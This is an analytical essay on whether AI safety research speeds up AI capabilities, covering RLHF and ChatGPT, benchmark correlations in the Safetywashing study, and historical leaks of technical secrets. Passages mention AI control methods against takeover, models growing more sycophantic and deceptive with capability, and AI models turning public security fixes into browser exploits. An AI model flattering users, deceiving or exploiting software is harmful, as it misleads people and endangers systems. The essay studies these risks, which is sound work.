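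There has been at least one attempt to estimate the effect of a single case, in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A critic argued that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total investment in 2023, which made the increase 2% to 5%. He then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought general AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, arguing that the new money was aimed more directly at general AI and that the release might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both figures are guesses, and they measure the effect of a company's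 product release, only part of which can be attributed to safety research. They are still much closer than the argument had suggested before the two agreed on what they were counting.

### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture argued that such small effects could make dangerous AI arrive significantly earlier, because if AI progress is exponential, a slight push today becomes a large difference later. That premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

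Suppose AI capability doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 32 times its present level, which takes five years. The time remaining is:

Years until dangerous AI = log₂(dangerous level / current level)

A discovery that raises the current level by 10% shortens this time by log₂(1.1), or about 0.14 years (seven weeks). That is exactly how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The gap in capability widens from 0.1 today to 3.2 in five years, but by then the field is moving 32 times as fast and still covers the gap in seven weeks. As one participant in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* put it, "Exponentials are memoryless," so the same 10% gain four years from now would also save seven weeks.

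Critics noticed that the "small increase" in Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. An increase that large would certainly matter, but only because it was so large to begin with. Conjecture replied with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion now, which would grow to about $12.4 billion after ten years at 20% a year. But if all AI investment grew at the same rate, the discovery's share of the total would not change.

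Faster growth alone wouldn't make the argument work, although a participant suggested that it might work if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that it keeps accelerating until it shoots upwards at a fixed date. Whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, a jump to a higher level skips the time the field would have taken to get there, and everything afterwards happens earlier by that amount.

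The result changes if the discovery raises the growth rate itself. A tool that makes all later progress 10% faster would shorten the five years by over five months. With only one year left, it would save about a month, so leaking such a tool early is worse than leaking it late. New investment can have the same effect if it continues and would not have come otherwise. Conjecture's better argument was that an impressive result attracts customers, attention and money. Christiano and his critic were trying to estimate this effect for ChatGPT.

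An early gain can also save less time than it first appears to, because progress may depend on something the gain doesn't speed up. Suppose capability is the product of the quality of methods and the amount of compute, and each doubles every two years. A discovery that puts methods a year ahead doesn't increase the supply of chips, so it brings dangerous AI forward by only six months.

### Whether someone else would have found it

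Christiano defended work on RLHF partly by arguing that others would have developed it anyway and that its side effects were a small part of total progress. This is a good reason to count only the time a discovery saves.

Conjecture replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge of AI, so even an obvious idea can go unused for a long time. It also said that if every safety researcher excused small accelerations in this way, the accelerations would quickly add up. Whether they do depends on who else would have found the idea. Suppose five safety groups are each about to find the same method, a month apart, and nobody else would find it for two years. Each group can truthfully claim that its own paper brought the method forward by only one month, even though together they brought it forward by two years.

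The argument over RLHF depended on a similar point. Christiano thought the OpenAI researcher John Schulman would have built it, or something equally good, anyway. The critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other laboratory with a comparable system, Anthropic, had many of the same people. The critic would have found independent teams elsewhere more convincing. The critic later argued that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse and which Microsoft seemed to have trained without RLHF. This relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

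Researchers who discount their leaks in this way have to discount their safety results too. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) argues that AI companies already pay for safety research that protects their brands and keeps them out of court, and will keep spending until another dollar on safety earns them no more than another dollar on capabilities. By this reasoning, someone who does the same work for them adds almost nothing and may free money for capabilities. According to the post, the argument doesn't hold for researchers who do the work better because they care about the outcome, and it applies much less to research aimed specifically at preventing extinction.

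Discounting safety and capability research equally doesn't change the leakage ratio. If others would soon have produced half of each in the example project, the project adds 10 units of safety research and 5 of capability research, and the ratio is still 0.5. But if others would have produced 18 of the 20 units of safety research and only 2 of the 10 units of capability research, the project adds 2 units of safety research and leaks 8 of capability research. The ratio is then 4, which fails even Carey's test. Safety work that companies want can therefore be worse than it looks if it uses a method they would not have thought of.

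### Whether early discovery prevents a sudden jump

Some researchers think early leaks can help by reducing overhang, the gap between what existing AI systems could do if used well and what people have so far got them to do. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower now but faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

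A commenter defending this view under Conjecture's post argued that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the dangerous stage forward by only half a year, since investment, chips and training new staff all take time. The other half of the lost year would come back later. If a year close to the dangerous stage is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, because researchers have better systems to study and the world takes the risk more seriously, the loss and the gain cancel out. The commenter did not think they usually would, and thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, the 2020 language model, and probably harmful since, though less so than people assumed.

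Conjecture objected that closing an overhang is the same as discovering a capability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group of AI Dungeon players knew the trick from that text game for years before it became widely known, and laboratories then trained models to use it. Conjecture thought the delay had drastically slowed progress. A commenter replied that the delay had almost no effect, because the trick spread when models became good enough to benefit from it and laboratories had discussed it many times.

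A little evidence suggests that if an advance brings AI forward by a year, that year is mostly lost for good, because progress does not slow later to compensate. A contributor from AI Impacts, a research group, described unpublished work on progress in AI and other technologies. If an early advance used up gains that would have come later, progress should slow after it, but the group found no sign that large advances changed the later rate of progress. The contributor warned that the data set was small and probably incomplete, and that the group had done no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also exponential, so they may not show what happens when a line of research is running out of easy gains.

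Another participant gave three conditions for closing an overhang to be clearly good. Someone must be almost certain to close it anyway. Closing it early must have no lasting effect on later capabilities, either by attracting money or by giving researchers more time to build on the result. The overhang must also not be the only thing holding back dangerous AI. These conditions are hard to meet, and a published discovery will usually fail the second, because publishing is how researchers get others to build on their work.

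The 2026 post extends the argument from sudden jumps to visible accidents. Minor failures alarm companies and governments, which then spend more on safety, so a project that prevents those failures may reduce spending elsewhere. In the race between the two dates, such a project adds to ΔF but lowers F'. If it contributed 20 units of safety research but cut the world's output from 5 units a year to 4.9, the safety date would move from 400 years away to 404, and the project would do harm without leaking anything. The post therefore favours having control methods, which restrain systems that might misbehave, ready but mostly unused until AI systems could take over if those methods weren't in use. Someone would have to recognise that point soon enough to deploy them, and the post describes its timing as highly uncertain.

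## How safety research adds to capabilities

Safety research can also help capability research. Training that makes a model obey its developer also makes it useful to customers. Understanding how a model works internally may help researchers build a better one. A test for a dangerous ability can also be used to train a model in that ability, and a published defence can show attackers the weakness it fixes.

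Researchers can't always avoid these effects by choosing a safer topic, because the same improvement may make a model both safer and more dangerous. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, gives the example of a language model that reasons better. The model gives fewer harmful or unhelpful answers, but it may also become better at deceiving people.

### Learning from human feedback

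The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. After its initial training, a language model predicts how a piece of text will continue. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, it may reply with more questions about stains, because web pages often list questions together. The model may have learned the right answer from its training data, but the user can't easily get it.

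To fix this, developers first have people write good answers to a range of requests, and they train the model to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a prediction:

Chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

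If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that A is chosen over B. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Finally, the language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. The language model may stumble on strange text that the reward model overrates, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

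Quantity to maximise = score − β × drift from the starting model

A large β keeps the model close to its old behaviour, and a small one lets it chase the reward model's mistakes.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short video clips. Safety researchers wanted this kind of method because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, and a robot that maximises a bad formula may do something nobody wanted. The researchers hoped that more powerful systems could learn people's goals in the same way.

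A model that does what people want is also a better product. Human feedback mostly makes a language model's existing knowledge easier to use, which helps a customer writing invoices as much as a developer trying to prevent harm. It adds little new knowledge. People also tend to prefer competent answers, so training on their preferences rewards competence along with good behaviour.

### What human feedback did for ChatGPT

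In an early 2023 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before the launch (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). He had expected someone else to build a chatbot with it. OpenAI kept urging developers to try, and eventually built one itself. Altman thought the pieces had been there "for a while" and was puzzled that ChatGPT surprised people so much.

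This is some evidence against the view that others were about to do the same thing anyway. However, in the discussion under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, one reader recalled that OpenAI had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots. Another assumed that Altman meant an earlier model trained on human-written examples without the reinforcement learning stage. Developers could have trained that model further on conversations, but OpenAI's service gave them no way to repeat the last stage of ChatGPT's training. The ten months may therefore reflect OpenAI's rules and tools more than how long rivals would have taken.

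The training method alone does not seem to have been enough to start a boom. A model very similar to ChatGPT had been on sale for most of a year without much public excitement before ChatGPT let anyone talk to one for free in late 2022.

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what was to blame for the boom. One, who thought safety research should avoid advancing capabilities as far as possible, argued that a safety team's work on InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier model trained with human feedback, had made ChatGPT arrive far sooner, and that ChatGPT had then pushed Google to compete harder and brought billions of dollars into the field. An opponent, apparently Christiano, since a reply credits him with early work on human feedback, blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said Anthropic had trained an extremely similar chatbot long before and had used it for research with almost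 no publicity, even though the company believed that demonstrations would help it raise money.

The comparison with Anthropic shows that a company can use the method without setting off a race, but this is less reassuring for a safety researcher who doesn't control the company's decisions. If there is an even chance that an employer will turn a new safety method into a product that brings dangerous AI forward by four weeks, the researcher should count two weeks of expected acceleration against the work, even if the same research would have been harmless at a more cautious company.

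Christiano and a critic had separately estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release alone, while the opponent estimated the effect of safety research as a whole. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought even adding a tenth more capability researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on compute. The commenter's earlier estimate of the average harm from safety work implied a similarly small effect.

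A third participant objected that counting people ignores the quality of their ideas. This participant argued that people worried about AI safety were unusually good at imagining general AI, and that one of their ideas, human feedback, had become widely used. The opponent answered that safety researchers had plenty of clever ideas, but that most were irrelevant to progress. In his view, the field consistently overrated cleverness and gained more by spending money on larger models. He thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by recognising this sooner than others, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

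GPT-3 is an awkward example for both of them. The opponent said that its developers were deliberately pursuing a big capabilities advance, so it doesn't count as a side effect of safety research. But any estimate of the safety community's overall effect on AI progress has to include it. A project's stated purpose may also be hard to separate from its commercial one if the researchers believe they need a leading model to do good safety work. The opponent was more sympathetic to objections to building leading models for that reason, and thought researchers should learn as much as they could from existing models before building bigger ones.

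### Honesty and the insides of models

The advocate believed that research on many safety topics does not improve general capabilities as a side effect. These topics included detecting unusual inputs, finding hidden malicious behaviour in a model, making models transparent, and making them honest. The opponent disagreed most strongly about honesty. Companies such as Google were reluctant to deploy AI systems that confidently make false statements, so a fix would be worth a great deal to them.

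The advocate replied by dividing truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy means having correct beliefs and is plainly a capability. Calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence, and honesty means reporting what one believes. A forecaster can be calibrated without being very accurate. If it rains on 30% of days, giving a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but almost useless to anyone choosing a day for a picnic. A system can also be honest but inaccurate if it sincerely reports a mistaken belief.

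This division helps researchers look for the part of a problem that adds least to capabilities. It doesn't fully answer the point about Google, because a well-calibrated model would still be easier to sell. The advocate accepted that safety has commercial value but called the effect very small compared with working directly on capabilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint about ChatGPT, which was largely about competition and investment.

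Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could add to capabilities more directly. If researchers found that a third of a network contributed almost nothing, a developer could remove that part and run the model more cheaply. The opponent thought work revealing what models do was particularly likely to have such effects. The advocate could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability, and said engineers were not getting useful ideas from it.

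The third participant expected this to change and pointed to a December 2022 paper on a new design for language models. Its designers used small artificial tasks to find out why an alternative to the standard design performed badly. One task came from interpretability research into how models continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. The alternative was poor at recalling earlier words and comparing them, so the designers added components that could do both. Interpretability research did contribute to capabilities here, but not in a leading model, which is what the advocate had asked for. The example also shows that a description of how a successful model works internally can help people build a quite different one.

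The opponent and the advocate agreed that a project's balance of safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but disagreed about whether researchers can be trusted to judge it. The opponent wanted people to subtract the harm of AI arriving sooner from the benefit of the safety work, and complained that he had seen few reasonable calculations to support so much concern about externalities. The advocate thought researchers should aim for minimal externalities, because researchers who are uncertain, under competitive pressure and fond of their own projects would get the calculation wrong.

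The advocate's rule makes most sense for a large field, where nobody can check every researcher's reasoning. How much harm it does depends on how many good projects it would exclude. Robustness research, which makes models behave reliably in unusual conditions, is a difficult case because unreliability also prevents companies from using AI for many jobs. The advocate most favoured robustness research on defences against inputs designed to fool a model, which made image recognition less accurate on ordinary pictures. The advocate said that if these defences ever became the best way to improve ordinary accuracy, many capability researchers would start working on them and safety researchers should move on to something else.

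### Reporting externalities

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety proposed that researchers analyse the side effects of their own papers on AI capabilities. They designed a form, the x-risk sheet, for authors to discuss how their work affects the risk of an existential catastrophe. They aimed the proposal largely at mainstream AI researchers, most of whom did not usually discuss such risks in their publications.

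A researcher could follow the proposal by testing the same model before and after applying a safety method. Suppose the method raises the share of attacks that the model resists from 60% to 75%. If the model's score on general knowledge stays at 80%, the method has no visible externality. If that score rises to 84%, the method may also have improved capabilities, and the researcher would need to explain the gain. The comparison takes few resources and gives a rough leakage ratio for one method on one model, but it can't show what other people will later build with the idea. InstructGPT's test scores, for example, would not have predicted the investment that followed ChatGPT.

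Hendrycks and Mazeika later contributed to a much broader study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether popular safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure anything besides general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its improved scores as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

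The team collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, and the team used it as each model's capability score.

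The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is exactly reversed. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team treated anything below 40% as low. The table gives results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

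| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
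| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A model's training compute predicted many of the scores about as well as its capability did. The results also support separating calibration from accuracy. In chat models, one measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score, which many researchers also use to judge calibration, had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so it rewards knowledge as well as proper confidence. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain scores 0.21 and one who knows the weather in advance scores a perfect 0, although both are perfectly calibrated.

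Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks are distinct from capability, and that anyone introducing a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. This would make it harder to pass off a bigger model as a safer one, but it would not measure leakage, because a correlation doesn't show whether work on safety makes models more capable. For example, larger models may score better on TruthfulQA even if a new method for avoiding misconceptions doesn't improve their mathematics. The team made a similar point about the Brier score, which is misleading for comparing different models but may isolate calibration when used to compare methods on a single model.

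The choice of models probably also strengthened the correlations. The models ranged from one with half a billion weights to systems hundreds of times larger. The smallest do badly on almost any test that requires understanding the question, so very different tests can produce similar rankings. Among leading models of roughly equal ability, the same benchmarks might be more informative about safety. The sample also included related models from the same developers, so it contained fewer than 26 independent cases, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

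Researchers also disagree about what the results mean for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Supporters of alignment research worry that in unfamiliar situations a system might keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues replied that if such failures persist as capabilities grow, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. The reply is fair, but it is a stronger criticism of the benchmarks than of the research.

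Altman claimed in the interview that alignment and capability were "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. The opponent in the discussion answered that systems should be judged by how safe they are at a given level of capability. A smart system may understand that people don't want it to kill them, but a weak system could not have killed them anyway, so getting to the smart system sooner doesn't help. By this standard, a safety researcher should try to raise a model's safety score above what its capability score predicts.

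The study's most worrying results are the negative correlations, which indicate problems that grew with capability. More capable chat models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The pattern was nearly as strong in the base models, at −65.6%, so human feedback may not fully explain it, even though it rewards answers that people like. If other problems also worsen with capability, the amount of safety research still needed will grow as AI improves.

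### Tests that become targets

A test for a dangerous ability needs a set of tasks and a way to grade the answers, and so does reinforcement learning. Suppose the safety team at Alder, the hypothetical laboratory that wanted a model to find flaws in software, writes 500 flawed programs and an automatic checker to measure how dangerous the model has become. If the team publishes them, Birch can train its own model on the programs and use the checker to supply the rewards. Even if Birch never trains on them, it can use its models' scores to choose between training methods.

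GPQA, the set of science questions in the table, has partly followed this path. Its designers meant it to help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. An experiment might test whether a non-expert can get reliable answers from a model that knows more. Such experiments need very hard questions, which are also a good measure of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Developers now routinely quote their GPQA scores when they announce a more capable model.

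Ren and colleagues also argued that researchers increasingly used the term scalable oversight for techniques that make a model better at mathematics, such as giving it feedback on each step of its reasoning instead of only on the final answer. Such feedback might help a supervisor catch a bad argument, but it can also teach a model to construct better ones. Measuring how much capability came from this work would require comparing models trained with and without it, which the correlations don't do. But they show that a higher score on GPQA or QuALITY is weak evidence that anyone has become better at supervising AI.

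### Fixes that show attackers where to look

The clearest recent example of a defence helping attackers comes from computer security. When programmers repair a flaw in open-source software, anyone can read the change and work out what was wrong, but users stay exposed until they receive the update. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because an attacker who might have searched millions of lines of code can start with the few that just changed.

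In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the delay between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

The Russian technology site iXBT gave more detail in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The researchers told GLM 5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the public code changes made since that version. Without further help, it picked out the security fixes and combined several flaws into an attack that could read a file on the victim's computer when the victim visited a web page. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome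 browser cost about $100,000 and failed.

Besides the published fixes, every attack relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model found again each time and used to escape the restrictions that browsers place on web pages. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, repaired that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The experiment therefore shows what a capable model can do with public fixes and a flaw it found itself, but not how much time the fixes saved. Comparing these results with those of a model that couldn't see the code changes would come closer to measuring the leak.

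Anthropic measured more directly what a model can do with a security fix. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them. The model also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. When Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its publicly available models, they could build some attacks too. Few people used to have the expertise to work backwards from a fix to an attack, which gave users some protection while they waited for an update.

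The value of that protection depends on timing. If a fix becomes public two weeks before most users receive it, a human team that needs three weeks to build an attack will finish too late to reach those users, but a model that needs two days leaves them exposed for twelve days. Mozilla already restricts access to its reports on repaired flaws until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), but the changed code remains visible. Epoch AI's researchers recommended delivering fixes faster and repairing flaws at different times if an attacker could combine them.

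That second recommendation may be difficult to follow. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview helped the Firefox team find 271 flaws, all of which it fixed in a single release. Each fix removes a weakness permanently, but it also gives attackers another place to look until users update. Mozilla expects defenders to win in the end. Attackers have long benefited from flaws that people could find with months of effort but machines could not, and AI now lets defenders find those flaws with little effort. This is plausible for a browser with a well-staffed security team and automatic updates, but less so for software that nobody maintains.

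Publishing a defence against a trick that gets past a model's safeguards can also teach people the trick. The developer of a closed model can avoid this problem by fixing the model before publishing. People who want to misuse an open-weight model can keep an old copy, learn the trick from the published defence and use it on that copy.

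## How long technical secrets have lasted in other fields

A researcher who withholds a dangerous result gains only the time until someone else learns it or finds it independently. In the 2015 discussion of the leakage ratio, the model's defenders guessed that secrets about AI would last twenty years at most. The technical secrets that economists and historians have studied usually lasted one to six years, though a few lasted much longer.

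### How soon rivals find out

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how fast companies' technical secrets reach their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

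Suppose a firm decides in January 2000 to develop a new plastic and finishes three years later. On Mansfield's averages, rivals would hear of the project by the middle of 2001, with eighteen months of work still to do, and would know how the plastic worked by early 2004. They could therefore start their own projects long before there was anything to copy. These averages are based on firms' own reports, so they leave out any leaks the firms didn't notice.

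*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used citations to measure how quickly research spreads. It covered about 2.4 million papers from 110 American universities and 230,000 from 200 leading industrial firms, all published between 1981 and 1999, along with 356,000 of the firms' patents. When one firm cited another, the most common lag was 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patents.

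To estimate these lags, they fitted a curve to the chance that a later work cites an earlier one after L years:

Chance of citation = A × e^(−β₁L) × (1 − e^(−β₂L))

The last factor rises as more people learn of the result, and the middle one falls as the result goes out of date. Because β₂ is tiny, the last factor is very close to β₂ × L, so the whole expression peaks when L equals 1/β₁. For chemistry papers from universities, β₁ was 0.351, so citations peaked after 2.85 years. Many citations come much later than the peak, so the average lag is about twice as long.

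A lag of 3.3 years does not necessarily conflict with Mansfield's one year, because a citation appears only after someone has learned of the result, done new research with it, written that up and waited for a journal or patent office. Citations within a single firm help to separate the time taken to learn of a result from the time taken by the later steps, because the firm's researchers can learn of a colleague's result before it is published.

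| Most common lag | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Citing another firm's work | 3.3 years | 4.8 years |
| Citing the same firm's work | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Extra delay for outsiders | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

The extra delay is close to Mansfield's figures. The subtraction gives only a rough estimate, because people in the same firm are also more likely to be working on the same problem. Still, it suggests that much of the citation lag is the time it takes to do and publish the next piece of research.

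Citation data also leave out any result that a firm never disclosed, as Adams and colleagues pointed out. Firms don't seem to have held back the papers they did publish for long, since they cited one another's papers just three months later than they cited university papers.

Distance made little difference to the average lag between universities, which was 4.6 years within 50 miles and 4.7 years at 3,000 miles. Field mattered more than distance. University citations peaked after 1.75 years in physics and 4.25 years in computer science, partly because computer science journals were slow to review papers. These data predate the habit of posting AI papers online before review, so the computer science figure is a poor guide to AI today.

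### From knowing to copying

A company that knows how a rival's product works still needs time to learn to make it. In a 1980s survey, managers in 129 American industries estimated how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table counts industries by their typical estimate for new products.

| Innovation | A year or less | One to three years | More than three years | Not possible in time |
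|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |

Patents slowed imitation even though the patent office publishes them, because competitors had to find a way to imitate the invention without infringing the patent. Anyone willing to ignore the law, such as a foreign weapons programme, could use the published description without that delay.

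Copying a major unpatented product was also expensive. The most common estimate was between 51% and 75% of what the original research had cost. An earlier study by Mansfield and two colleagues, cited by Adams and colleagues, similarly put the cost of imitation at about two-thirds of the cost of innovation. Most of the saving probably comes from avoiding dead ends, since the copier still has to design, test and manufacture the product.

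The managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology from 1 to 7. For new products, they rated doing their own research highest, at 5.0, followed by taking the product apart, at 4.8. One manager said that working out what a competitor had done could also help with a firm's other research. A company with no laboratory can't learn through its own research, and in most industries the managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

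### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a review of the historical evidence, reports that spies in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow. Two of them separately supplied the plutonium design. Soviet intelligence also obtained methods of separating uranium, plans of the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, data on reactors and small physical samples. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies.

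The plutonium design was especially valuable because the Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. A uranium bomb is simpler, but making one from the poorer ore available to the Soviet Union would have been slower and more expensive. That ore was good enough for producing plutonium, so the leaked design weakened the Allies' control over materials as well as information.

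Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government itself released an account of the atomic bomb project, the Smyth Report. Officials thought the Soviet Union could easily get most of the contents anyway, and hoped that one authorised account would stop journalists and former employees from revealing more. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of engineers and workers.

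General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the most advanced technical details needed protecting. His critics thought even a general outline would save a rival a lot of time. According to the historian Michael Gordin, the critics were more right than wrong. An outline shows which approaches are worth funding, which a government planning new factories needs to know before it needs the details.

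Another historian, David Holloway, estimated that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, six or seven years after the American test. By that estimate, spying saved two or three years. He thought the country would have succeeded anyway because it had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, competent engineers and its own research on chain reactions between 1939 and 1941. He also thought Soviet scientists could use the stolen information so well only because they were already so advanced.

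Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists repeatedly checked what they received, partly in case it was American disinformation, and then had to adapt it. He accepts that spying spared them much uncertainty. The review's counterargument is that checking a design should be easier than inventing one. This is probably right, but the Soviet decision to copy is weak evidence for it. The programme's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, so they might have preferred a proven design even if copying it took as long as developing their own.

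Without the spies who sped up the Soviet bomb by two or three years, the Korean War might have started later or not at all. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

### What documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that building a bomb depends on judgement that people acquire from experience and from one another. They argued that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the old plans.

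The dates partly support their argument. The Manhattan Project took about three years, and the Soviet Union needed four after the war, despite its spies and the Smyth Report. Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb. But both countries also had to build an industry from scratch, with less money than the United States. Britain's experience suggests that even skilled people can't save much of the time it takes to build plants and produce the material.

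Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Living organisms are sensitive to small differences in handling, so a written procedure may fail in a new laboratory until experienced staff adapt it. Her cases include Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and trained scientists but tried and failed to make biological weapons. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't easily learn from one another.

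Skill at choosing research problems may be even harder to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that a spy could transfer it by moving to the rival programme, but Soviet officials didn't fully trust the spies who moved, so they made limited use of them.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) collects 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, with China the beneficiary in 80% of them. Revenue and research spending at the victim firms fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms where the attempted theft failed saw no such fall, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses. However, Chinese exports in the affected industries dropped at first and then recovered, with no net gain.

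That could mean that Chinese firms had the documents but not the skill to use them fully. Exports are an indirect measure, though, since a firm may use stolen technology to sell at home. The victims' large revenue losses also suggest that someone was able to use the material. And some secrets take little skill to use. An employee of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

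A difference in experience reconciles the nuclear and biological cases. Soviet physicists could fill the gaps in the documents because they had spent years on the same problems, while Aum's scientists had no comparable experience. Stolen documents save the most time for followers that could eventually have succeeded without them.

### When someone else finds it

Even if a discovery is kept perfectly secret, someone else can make it independently. Public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, is a well-documented example. For centuries, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that in principle this was unnecessary, because the receiver could give everyone a key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them.

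Ellis didn't have a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in an evening. His colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a secret number over a line that others could listen to. GCHQ didn't disclose any of this until 1997, but researchers in the United States had found all three results long before.

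| Result | Found at GCHQ | Published openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of separate keys | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a secret number in the open | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

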